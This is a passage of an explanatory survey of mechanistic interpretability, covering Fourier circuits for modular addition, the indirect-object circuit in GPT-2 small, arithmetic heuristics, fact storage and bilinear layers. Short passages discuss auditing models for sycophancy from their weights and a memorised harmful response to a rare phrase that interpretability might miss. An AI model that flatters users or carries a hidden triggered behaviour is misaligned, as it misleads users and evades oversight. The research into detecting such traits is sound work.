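The model reads three tokens (a, b and an equals sign) and gives its answer at the third. It has a width of 128, four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly memorised these but got the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed improvement called grokking.

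Like the networks that Yip and colleagues studied, the trained model treats numbers as angles on a circle. Adding numbers then means adding angles, and going past 113 means coming round the circle again. For one frequency k, with w = 2πk/113, it works like this:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into cos(w(a + b)), which equals cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and into the matching sine.
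3. The output matrices turn the two values into cos(w(a + b − c)) for every possible answer c. This equals 1 when c is right and less otherwise.

The model does this for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results. One frequency would barely separate the right answer from the wrong ones, because some wrong answer always scores cos(2π/113), about 0.998, against 1 for the right one. With five equally weighted frequencies, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, because a wrong answer that scores high on some frequencies scores low on others.

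### How Fourier analysis exposed the algorithm

A Fourier transform rewrites a series of numbers as a sum of waves. Nanda and colleagues applied it to each dimension of the embedding table, across the input numbers 0 to 112. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable size, and the later layers used five of them.

They could do the same for the neurons because they could list every input, which let them record each neuron's behaviour as a complete table of 113 by 113 values. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in the table.

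The formula describes a neuron's value after the ReLU directly in terms of a and b, so the activation function does not have to be expanded. A fixed matrix, W_U W₂, then maps the neuron values to the logits. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, accounted for nearly all of that matrix.

Nanda and colleagues then tested the account by changing the model:

- Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%, from a tiny starting value.
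- Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply. Removing everything except the five cut it by 70%.
- Removing the ten directions from the neurons' output raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers (4.73).

The third test is the strongest because it shows that the model has no other good way to reach the answer. The account still lacks a good formula for 79 neurons, which the researchers left unchanged when they replaced the rest.

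Reverse engineering therefore worked despite the MLP layer, but the task made it much easier. The researchers knew every right answer and could tabulate every neuron's activations. Modular arithmetic also has a natural set of coordinates, given by the Fourier transform, and nobody knows what the equivalent would be for a paragraph of English.

Choosing the wrong coordinates can hide an algorithm even on a task this small. Earlier work on networks that learn modular multiplication found that their weights used all frequencies at once, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the weights looked messy because researchers had analyzed them with the Fourier transform for addition. The transform suited to multiplication gives a sparse picture, in which the network turns multiplication into addition by taking logarithms. Modulo 7,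 for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. This method is as simple as the one for addition, but researchers needed the right number theory to see it.

### When every answer is known but the algorithm is disputed

Networks with nearly the same design can solve modular addition differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong and colleagues (2023) called the algorithm above the Clock and described a second one, the Pizza. A Pizza network averages the points for a and b instead of multiplying their sines and cosines. The average lies halfway between the two, at the angle w(a + b)/2, which explains the half-angle in Yip and colleagues' formula. Its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so the signal almost vanishes when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, which does not happen in the Clock.

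Both kinds of network give the right answers, and modest changes to the training settings determine which one appears. Networks without attention differ too. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that one abstract algorithm lies behind all these variants, but notes earlier findings that one-layer MLPs use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, and one-layer transformers far fewer. Even so, later work often starts from the published answer. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), a study of modular polynomials, assumes a trigonometric algorithm because its models have attention.

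The disagreement went further for group operations, which generalise modular addition. An example is combining two shuffles of five cards into a third. There are 120 shuffles and so 14,400 pairs, few enough to check them all. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that networks represent each shuffle as a matrix and multiply the matrices, as the Clock composes rotations. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) reverse-engineered networks for the same task and concluded instead that the neurons respond to sets of related shuffles, such as all those that move the first card to third place.

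Running every input could not settle the disagreement, because both accounts predict the right answers. Wu and colleagues (2024) later drew on both to give a fuller description, and could derive useful accuracy guarantees from it but not from either earlier account. If specialists can disagree about a one-layer network with 14,400 inputs, a plausible explanation of a language model deserves a good deal of suspicion.

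### One task at two scales

Indirect object identification is useful here because researchers have explained how it works both in a tiny model trained only on that task and in a general language model.

| | Adhikari's model | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1 layer, 2 heads, width 8 | 12 layers, 144 heads, width 768 |
| MLP layers | None | 12, left running |
| Trained on | This task only | Web text |
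| Inputs studied | All 60 | Samples from 15 templates |
| Heads in the explanation | 2 | 26 |
| Right name preferred | 100% | 99.3% |

The tiny model saw all 60 inputs in every training batch, so its perfect score doesn't show whether it generalises. Its solution also isn't the only compact one. Adhikari trained a second model with two layers of one head each, and it solved the task by composition, which is impossible in the one-layer model because its heads cannot use each other's output. When the second layer's queries could not use the first layer's output, accuracy fell by nearly 100 percentage points.

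In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. For each head, they replaced what it sent along one chosen route with what it would have sent for a sentence containing three unrelated names. If the model's preference for the right name fell, the route mattered. For "After Ana and Luis sat down, Luis passed the salt to", the circuit they found works roughly as follows:

1. At the second "Luis", some heads detect that the name has occurred before. A few look straight back to the first "Luis", while induction heads look at the word after it.
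2. At "to", four heads pick up this information from the second "Luis". What they pass on is mainly the position of the first "Luis", and to a lesser extent the name itself.
3. That signal steers three name-mover heads away from "Luis". They attend to "Ana" instead and copy it.

This route is longer than the tiny model's, and parts of it are odd. Induction heads normally help to predict that a word will be followed by whatever followed it last time, which here would be "sat". In this circuit, their output serves as a pointer instead. Two other heads reliably reduce the model's preference for the right name, possibly to stop it from being overconfident. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, that preference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying.

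Adhikari suggests that circuits in general models may be overly complex because those models have to serve many tasks. That is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it, because GPT-2 small also has to handle real sentences, with varied wording and names in different places. Some of the extra heads may be necessary for that.

*A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (Heimersheim and Janiak, 2023) describes a third case, between these two, in a model trained on ordinary text and code. Given a function whose arguments are "path", "mode" and "limit", and documentation that has already covered the first two, the model should name "limit" next. Heimersheim and Janiak traced this prediction to a small set of heads working over several layers. The model had no MLP layers for the analysis to omit, so heads could in principle explain everything. But one head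 did two different jobs at different positions, so even in this model researchers could not assume that each head had a single function.

### What the 87% measures

Wang and colleagues' score is the difference between the logits of the two names. In the full model, the right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, and the 26 heads alone kept 87% of that lead. The score therefore measures only the choice between those names. The full model gave the right name a probability of 49% on average, and the score doesn't measure how the model divided the rest.

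The averages that replaced the other heads' outputs also contributed to the 26 heads' performance, as did the MLP layers, which were left running. Knocking out a single MLP layer usually did little damage, except for the first. But knocking out all the later layers, whose role is unexplained, left the model unable to do the task.

A high score also doesn't mean that a circuit is complete. A smaller circuit without the backup heads or the two opposing heads came within 0.1 of the full model's lead, closer than the 26-head circuit did. To test completeness, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the heads were chosen at random, but a deliberate search found sets whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09, nearly the size of the original lead. Parts of the model outside the 26 heads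 could evidently produce much of that lead.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders later found, in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), that seemingly minor changes in how researchers ablate the parts of the model outside the circuit can change faithfulness scores considerably. They argue that a published score reflects the experimenters' choices as well as the circuit.

The results also depend on the choice of sentences. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the right name, such as "Ana had a good day", GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of the wrong name had no such effect. They designed this attack using what they knew about the circuit, so its success is evidence that their account was at least partly right. But they could not fully explain the result, because some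 of the heads now attended to the second "Ana", a pattern absent from the sentences they had studied. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on a different set of prompts. That paper may also have used a stricter measure, so its figure isn't directly comparable with those of Wang and colleagues.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The overall algorithm for this task was similar across sizes, though larger models used more components. It also stayed the same during training, even when different heads took over its steps. So a finding in a small model can be a good guide to a larger one, at least on a task that both do well.

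### What researchers lose without a target

Wang and colleagues could write down a procedure before they started: list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other. They therefore had something to look for in each head, two sets of sentences that differed in only the relevant respect, and a single number to measure. A researcher who wants to know what the thirtieth layer of a language model does with a page of a novel has no wrong answer to subtract from the right one, and no obvious text to compare the page with.

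Even with a target, it is hard to know when a circuit is complete. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues accepted the smallest circuit that reached 80% of the full model's performance, and they point out that no definitive test of completeness exists. Wang and colleagues' completeness test is slow, and few people use it. Without a target, researchers have no such threshold to use, except perhaps one based on the model's overall loss, and a circuit that explains the loss on all text would have to include almost the whole model.

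Known answers cause a different problem when researchers want to automate interpretability. They test an AI system on circuits that people have already mapped, but the system's training data may include the published results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer from the language model GPT-5 that describes the indirect object circuit by citing the heads "reported for GPT-2-small". The answer credits the discovery to Anthropic, though Wang and colleagues worked at Redwood Research. Such an answer can be largely correct even if the system has not analyzed the model.

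### Naming a game from 17,253 weights

A November 2026 result seemed not to need an answer known in advance. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) took small game-playing networks with 17,253 weights each, printed the weights as text, and asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra which game each network had learned. Astra had no tools and could not run the networks, but it correctly named all four games: Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway.

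A much smaller open model can also do this. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (2026), Willison describes running the same prompts on Qwen 3.8 27B, which named three of the games in 46 to 65 minutes each and was still working on Freeway when he published.

But the networks were unusually easy to read. Their inputs form a 10 by 10 grid with five channels, and the prompt gave the channels names such as "agent" and "moving objects". Goedecke (2026) shows in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that three lines of code can turn the first layer into a map of which cells matter. In Breakout, the agent's weights lie along the bottom row, where the paddle is. About 16,000 of the 17,253 weights are in this first layer, so nearly all of them connect directly to an input with a known meaning. Tokens gave the attention-only tables the same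 advantage.

Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, removed the labelled grid. These networks played Atari games from the console's 128 bytes of memory, and Claude Opus 5.5, a different language model from the one in the original study, had to name the game. It was right in 14 of 20 attempts, always for Pong and Freeway but never for Ms. Pac-Man. For Breakout and Pong, it found the bytes with the largest weights and matched them to memory maps it recalled from elsewhere. It also found the important bytes for Ms. Pac-Man, but recalled no map that fitted them.

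Two more of Kundu's tests separate reading from recall. When the networks had learned simple control tasks, Claude named whichever familiar benchmark had the same number of inputs and outputs in 47 of 56 attempts. It did well when it had a known mechanism to look for. From the middle layers of three small text models, it picked out the main induction head in all 15 attempts, using the matrix products that Elhage and colleagues had published. But when asked what language the same models had learned, it answered "English" all 15 times, though one had learned Python and another Japanese in Roman letters.

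Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar split with image classifiers. Claude correctly saw that one network's outputs fell into two groups, vehicles and animals. When Ahmed reordered the outputs, Claude still found the groups but named the individual outputs according to the dataset's usual order, so every name was wrong. Most of these tests were single runs, and none involved Astra.

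These experiments show that a language model can extract real structure from thousands of raw numbers, which no person could do by eye. That could make reading weights at scale much easier. But identifying the game a network plays doesn't explain how the network plays it, and the prompt had already said that there was a game to identify. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of work, has ten weight-reading tasks, each with a reference solution from public methods. Requiring these solutions makes the tasks possible to score but also limits them to things researchers already know how to find.

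The closest test to what a safety auditor would want concerned sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Given two versions of a small language model, Astra failed in all four attempts to identify the sycophantic one from the weights. It chose correctly three times, but only after it could see attention patterns on texts it had written. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that three correct choices would happen by chance one time in eight. Claude did better in Kundu's version, choosing correctly from the weights in all six attempts across three pairs of models. In both studies, the researchers had named the trait in advance, so neither model had to discover a behaviour without being told what to look for.

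## Arithmetic rules and stored facts: behaviour with no short description

The networks that learned modular addition used one method for all 12,769 inputs, so finding the method explained every answer. Much of what a language model does may instead depend on thousands of rules or facts, each useful for only a few inputs, with no single procedure that covers them all. A researcher who could interpret every neuron would then still have a very long list of rules and facts. Ordinary arithmetic and recalling facts are two well-studied examples.

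### Thousands of small rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four general language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The models were Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. The numbers ran from 0 to 300, and every number, including the answer, was a single token. Most of the detailed results come from Llama3-8B, which got 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications right.

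To find which components mattered, the team replaced one component's output at a time with its output on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =". Few attention heads made a difference; six were enough for addition, subtraction or division, and multiplication needed 20. Three of these heads were used in all four operations, and they copied the first number, the operator and the second number to the last position. MLP layers in the second half of the model then computed the answer there.

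About 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5%, were enough to answer correctly when the team fixed the rest at their average values. That makes 3,200 neurons per operation over 16 layers. To see what each one did, the team plotted its value for every pair of numbers. Most of the plots showed one of a few kinds of pattern:

| Kind of rule | When the neuron fires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the answer lies in some interval | Subtractions with answers from 150 to 180 |
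| Remainder | A number or the answer leaves a certain remainder | Subtractions with answers divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | Certain digits have fixed values | Additions with a 6 in the tens place of the answer |
| Equal numbers | Both numbers are the same | Subtracting a number from itself, which promotes "0" |
| Several answers | The answer is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | Divisions with answers of 4, 5 or 7 |

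Some of these neurons directly raise the logits of answers that fit the rule. Others respond to only one of the two numbers and pass information to later layers.

The team matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one rule, but the standard for a match was loose. If a rule covered 1,000 problems, a neuron matched it when at least 600 of them were among the 1,000 problems that activated the neuron most strongly. Each neuron could also match any of many ranges and remainders. The 91% is therefore better evidence that such patterns are common than that the rules describe the neurons exactly.

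The ablations are more convincing. When the team switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other problems fell less. The team also chose neurons for individual problems, using only the numbers involved to decide which rules applied. Switching off these neurons reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number from rules that did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 of the chosen neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

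### 226 − 68, rule by rule

For this subtraction, one neuron in Llama3-8B promotes answers between 150 and 180. Suppose that a second neuron promotes answers ending in 8, that a third promotes answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and that each adds 1 to the logit of every number that fits:

| Possible answer | From 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder of 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
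| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 128 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

158 is the only number that fits all three rules, though each rule alone also allows other numbers. The order of the rules doesn't matter, and no neuron performs the whole subtraction.

If the second neuron does not fire, 158 ties with nine other numbers, from 152 to 179. Nikankin and colleagues found that real errors seem to arise in a similar way. The problems that Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than those it got right. But those neurons together added slightly less to the right answer's logit, either because some did not fire on problems they should have covered or because they promoted the answer too weakly.

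A list of 3,200 rules is much shorter than a table of answers to all 90,601 possible additions of two whole numbers from 0 to 300, but much longer than the method children learn at school. In the earliest saved copy of Pythia-6.9B from training that could do arithmetic well, the rules were already the main source of correct answers. They then developed gradually, so they don't seem to be left over from an early stage of learning.

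### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue instead that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add numbers from 0 to 99 with a version of the Clock, the algorithm that small networks use for modular addition.

In their account, the residual stream represents a number a by nine quantities: a itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The pair with period 10 depends only on the last digit, and the cosine with period 2 shows whether the number is odd or even. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, so they call the whole representation a generalised helix. GPT-J uses it in three stages:

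1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position.
2. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for a + b.
3. MLP layers 19 to 27, with a few heads, convert that helix into logits.

To test whether the model relies on the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on one sum and inserted its representation of a number from another sum. Inserting the full vector raised the logit of the other sum's answer by up to 8.34. A helix fitted to that vector raised it by 7.21, and a polynomial with as many terms raised it by 3.09. Keeping only the nine directions in which the vectors varied most raised it by 6.13. The helix therefore captured what mattered for addition better than a general-purpose summary of the same size, but it did worse than that summary on three of five other number tasks.

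GPT-J still completed 80% of the problems when 1% of its neurons worked normally and the rest were fixed at their averages. Waves with the same four periods described the inputs to those neurons well enough to keep about three quarters of that performance.

Kantamneni and Tegmark expect that in the second stage the MLP layers use trigonometric identities to combine the two helices, but they could not isolate this computation. The helix for a + b mattered less in Llama3.1-8B, perhaps because that model uses gated neurons.

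### Whether the two accounts conflict

The two accounts largely describe the same neurons, one by their input and the other by their output. Suppose a neuron's input is cos(2π(s − 8)/10), where s is the sum. The input is 1 when s ends in 8, 0.81 when it ends in 7 or 9, and lower for every other digit. With a bias of −0.9 and a ReLU, the neuron fires only for sums ending in 8. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe the input wave, and Nikankin and colleagues would describe the digit pattern in the output. Similarly, a wave with period 2 can become a rule for even numbers, and the linear part of the helix can become a rule for a range of numbers.

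Some rules do not fit this explanation. Nikankin and colleagues also tested for rules based on remainders after division by numbers such as 3 and 7, which waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 would not produce directly. The two studies also gave GPT-J different problems. It got 80.5% of sums right in the 2025 study, which used smaller numbers and added instructions to the prompt, and 23% of additions right in the 2024 study.

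The accounts could conflict over the second stage, which is still unexplained. The models have an algorithm in the full sense if one mathematical identity combines the helices for every pair of numbers, but only a collection of rules whose combined output happens to be a helix if thousands of neurons each handle some of the pairs. The tests so far fit both possibilities.

Attribution graphs suggest that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers using a small lookup table inside something that otherwise resembles an algorithm. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the answer, while a parallel path works out that a 6 and a 9 give a last digit of 5. If the estimate narrows the answer to ten consecutive numbers, the last digit determines which one is correct. The lookup table is in the second path, which uses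 features for particular pairs of final digits. There are only 100 such pairs.

Addition has a short, correct description that researchers can compare with whatever method a model uses, but there is no short description of which athletes play which sports.

### The athlete study

Recalling a fact may also involve adding up separate contributions. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) report in *Summing Up The Facts* that several independent mechanisms promote the right answer to prompts such as which country the Colosseum is in. In 2023, a Google DeepMind team led by Nanda had tried to find out how MLP layers store such facts.

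The team asked Pythia 2.8B whether athletes played baseball, basketball or American football, and chose 1,500 athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above one half. The task was suitable because a person's sport is hard to guess from their name, so the model must have memorised most of the answers.

The team first removed everything the task did not need. One attention head in layer 16 reads the sport from the last token of the name. Replacing the rest of the model after that point with a linear classifier, built from the weights of that head and the unembedding, lowered accuracy only from 100% to 98%. The text before the name and attention after the first two layers both mattered little. For two-token names, those first two layers could be replaced by the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector. This left five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons, which still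 gave the right sport for 86% of the athletes tested.

These layers have to do something nonlinear. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but a linear map that scores both names highly for basketball must also score "Michael Duncan" or "Tim Jordan" highly. Skip-trigrams fail on the four-sentence language for the same reason.

Google DeepMind's team tested two explanations. In the simpler one, single neurons detect combinations of names. A neuron might fire only when the first name is "Michael" and the surname is "Jordan", then write everything the model knows about him. Each neuron could serve several athletes. This explanation made three predictions, and all of them failed:

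- The five layers should work independently. In fact, cutting the connections between them did considerable damage, especially the connections from the first of the five.
- The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The team ablated neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. The effects on different facts were almost unrelated, except for two facts that were both years.
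- The neurons that write the sport should combine the names themselves. The team measured how much more strongly each neuron responded to a full name than its responses to the separate names would predict. For the median neuron, only about 23% of this extra response came from its own activation function. Earlier layers had already done most of the combining.

In the second explanation, the first few layers scramble each name into a code that has almost nothing in common with the code for any other name, even one with the same surname. Later layers use that code to look up the sport. If so, a linear classifier should not be able to read the sport from the early layers. But it partly could from the start, and its accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. Known names also produced larger MLP outputs than unknown ones, which pure scrambling would not cause.

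The second explanation did correctly predict that the MLP outputs would lose most of the simple additive structure of the name vectors. A mixture of scrambling and early recognition might therefore be right, but the team found this weaker version extremely hard to test because almost any result would fit it.

The team did find one neuron with a clear role. Given a random baseball player and a random athlete from another sport, it responded more strongly to the baseball player 89% of the time. Ablating it raised the loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also fired on the word "External" in "External links" and on part of the word "goalkeeping". Most of the computation was spread over many other neurons.

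The team eventually recommended treating the early MLP layers as a lookup table that turns a name into a vector of facts. Researchers could then study what the vector contains and how later layers use it, without knowing how the table works. This was a reasonable response to one hard case, though 1,500 facts are few for testing explanations of 50,000 neurons. Later work also found that neurons involved in a fact often stand for related concepts, which suggests that some steps inside the table may be readable.

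### Why unrelated facts have no shorter description

Google DeepMind's team thinks the difficulty lies in memorisation itself. An image classifier can detect edges on the way to recognising an object, because edges are useful for many images. Knowing which team LeBron James plays for is little help in working out Donovan Mitchell's. A network can therefore memorise such facts without general intermediate steps. One of its neurons might have a value of 3 for James, 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge and other values for everyone else, with no simpler description. Listing those values for every neuron would be exact, but it would only replace one table of facts with thousands of tables of neuron values.

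The counting argument that limits how many pairwise ANDs a layer can compute applies here too. If each of F people has one of V equally likely answers, it takes F log₂ V bits to specify the whole table. There are too few shorter descriptions to cover every possible table, and fewer than one table in 500 can have a description at least ten bits shorter. If the facts are unrelated, a complete account of them will almost certainly be as long as the table, even with a better interpretability method.

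The counting argument is weaker for the athlete study than it might seem. With three equally likely sports and a given list of names, the answers for 1,500 athletes take about 2,400 bits, or 300 bytes. The team already had this table of answers but lacked an explanation of how roughly 260 million weights produced them. The counting argument doesn't rule out a short explanation.

Real facts are also partly related to one another. Most English plurals end in "s", but a speaker has to memorise exceptions such as "children". The team calls this memorisation with rules of thumb. Athletes' sports partly fit this description, since the last token of an athlete's name alone predicted the sport better than chance. Each such rule leaves fewer facts to memorise, but does not remove the exceptions.

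Checking cases has the same limit. The Max-of-K proofs were short because one worst case could stand for thousands of similar inputs. When facts are unrelated, a correct answer about one person doesn't guarantee a correct answer about another, so each fact needs its own check.

### How much a model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage by training models on invented biographies. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, which together carry a little under 50 bits of information. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, across a wide range of sizes and shapes. With 100 exposures, this fell to about 1 bit.

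Models with no MLP layers also stored close to 2 bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times. A large attention-only model trained on enough unrelated facts would therefore have no short complete description either.

Other measurements give different figures. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed a similar procedure with another family of small transformers and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the earlier measurement and the 3.6-bit result into a range of 2 to 4 bits, but the 0.8-bit result shows that capacity depends on the model and the training.

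If these figures held at production size, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with its 1.6 trillion parameters, could store:

| Bits per parameter | Source of the figure | Total capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Random data, small transformers, 2026 | 160 gigabytes |
| 1 | Facts met 100 times, 2024 | 200 gigabytes |
| 2 | Facts met 1,000 times, 2024 | 400 gigabytes |
| 3.6 | Random data, 2025 | 720 gigabytes |

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could store 3.2 trillion bits, more than 200 times as much.

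This is an upper limit, and the model probably stores far fewer unrelated facts. Some capacity must go to grammar, code and other general skills, and many facts appear only rarely in the training data. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful text with seven times as much junk, models stored 20 times less of the useful knowledge after 100 exposures to it. Dividing a model into experts reduced capacity much less, by a factor of about 1.3 in their test.

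But even a small share would be too much to read. Suppose only 1% of the 2-bit capacity holds unrelated facts, and each fact takes 10 bits, enough to choose among about 1,000 possible answers. The model would then hold 3.2 billion facts. Reading one per second without a break would take about 100 years.

### A short rule for storing a long list

A memory's contents can be long even if its mechanism is simple. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to write down the weights of a fact-storing MLP layer directly, without training. The method builds on the Hebbian memory, a design from the 1970s and 1980s.

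Each fact links a key vector k, for "France" perhaps, to a value vector v, for "Paris". A plain Hebbian memory multiplies each value by its key and adds up the results in one matrix:

W = Σⱼ vⱼ kⱼᵀ

Multiplying W by the key for France returns the vector for Paris, plus a little of every other value. The amount of each other value depends on how much its key overlaps with the key for France. If the overlaps are small enough, Paris still gets the highest score.

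The MLP version adds a layer of neurons to reduce this interference:

φ(x) = (Ax) ⊙ (Gx)

MLP(x) = Bφ(x), with B = Σⱼ vⱼ φ(kⱼ)ᵀ

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so these are gated neurons without the switch. A and G contain random numbers, and only B depends on the facts. With enough neurons, the layer behaves almost as if it squared the overlaps between keys. An overlap of 0.2 becomes 0.04, so unrelated facts interfere much less.

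Because A and G are random, every neuron responds to nearly every key and helps store nearly every fact. The individual neurons therefore can't be interpreted, but three formulas explain the whole layer. The athlete study looked for meaningful steps inside the lookup, and this construction shows that a lookup can have a simple explanation even if it has no such steps.

When keys and values point in evenly spread directions, the number of parameters the method needs to store F facts grows in proportion to F log F, the same rate as the minimum from the counting argument. But even an improved version, which fits A and G to the data, needed 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a trained layer that stored the same facts.

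Garcia and colleagues also prove that any MLP layer can be rewritten as a Hebbian memory of its own inputs and outputs, under a mild technical condition. This doesn't show that trained language models store facts by this rule, because the identity follows from a few lines of algebra and holds whatever the layer does. It would apply equally to a layer that had learned modular addition. Their experiments used single-layer transformers, and they leave pretrained language models to future work. They call the approach "constructive, rather than mechanistic" interpretability in a companion post, *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026).

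Garcia and colleagues edited a model's facts by replacing the layer that stored them. They trained a one-layer transformer to recall who wrote each book, with a fixed MLP layer holding the facts, then swapped in a layer that stored a revised list and left the rest of the model alone. In the main test, the MLP layers came from ordinary training rather than the formulas. With 10% of the facts changed, the edited model scored 0.999 on a combined measure of whether it recalled the new facts, kept the others and gave the same answers to rephrased questions. The best existing editing method scored 0.550. The edited model's predictions for the rest of the text barely changed.

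### What researchers can explain without every entry

We can understand how a model uses a table of stored facts without reading every entry. The athlete study explained most of the computation around the lookup, and anyone who wants a particular entry can get it by prompting the model. For arithmetic, knowing the kinds of rule was enough to predict which neurons a problem depended on.

A description of this sort covers what the entries have in common, so it would be least helpful for a single unusual entry, such as a harmful response a model has memorised for one rare phrase. The description could be right about the mechanism and about billions of other entries without revealing this one, and the researcher would have to know the phrase to look it up.

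## Models built or re-expressed to be easier to read

Researchers can also change a model before they try to read it, or rewrite its weights in another form. Each change removes one suspected obstacle and leaves most of the others in place, so researchers can measure how much that obstacle mattered by how much easier the model becomes to read.

### Bilinear layers: dropping the activation function

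A bilinear layer is a gated MLP layer without the switch. It computes

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

MLP(x) = P g(x)

where W and V map the residual stream vector up to the neurons and P maps the result back down. Each neuron is the product of two linear functions, so every output is a sum of products of two inputs, with fixed coefficients. Polynomial fits to ordinary MLP layers only approximate the layer, but this formula is exact.

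Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, start by choosing an output direction, such as the one that raises a particular logit. The layer's output in that direction is

xᵀQx, where Q = Σₐ uₐ wₐ vₐᵀ

Here wₐ and vₐ are neuron a's rows of W and V, and uₐ is the neuron's effect in the chosen direction. Since x appears on both sides, Q can be replaced by its symmetric part without changing the output. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors eᵢ with real eigenvalues λᵢ, which gives

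xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ (eᵢ · x)²

Each term now depends on a single direction, and no cross terms remain. Suppose a neuron should detect "very good", and v and g are each 1 when their word is present. The neuron computes v × g, and the eigenvectors rewrite this as

vg = (v + g)²/4 − (v − g)²/4

With one word present, the two terms are ¼ and −¼, which cancel. With both, they are 1 and 0.

Pearce and colleagues found the same pattern in a six-layer language model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple stories. One feature fires on words such as "not" and flips the sentiment of the next word. It depends on input features for negation words and input features that predict negative words such as "bad". Neither kind has much effect alone. The feature's matrix has one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66). The terms for these two eigenvalues predicted the feature's value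 with a correlation of 0.66 when it was active. The researchers picked this circuit as an especially clear case, but in three models of up to 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features.

These output features came from sparse autoencoders. Training one autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error hardly changed. The same layer can therefore look simple or complicated depending on which output directions a researcher chooses.

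In a shallow image classifier, the directions are known in advance because each output is a digit. For the digit 5, the leading eigenvectors detect the horizontal stroke at the top and the curve at the bottom. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit preserved nearly all the accuracy. Pearce and colleagues also used the weights alone to build faint patterns that made the classifier misread digits.

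Another test used a puzzle in which a network labels images by a secret rule. Earlier researchers had solved it using the training data and a hint. In a bilinear network trained on the same labels, a single eigenvector revealed the rule by comparing each image with one particular picture of a 1 and with that picture's negative. The eigenvector method could not interpret the original network, which was not bilinear.

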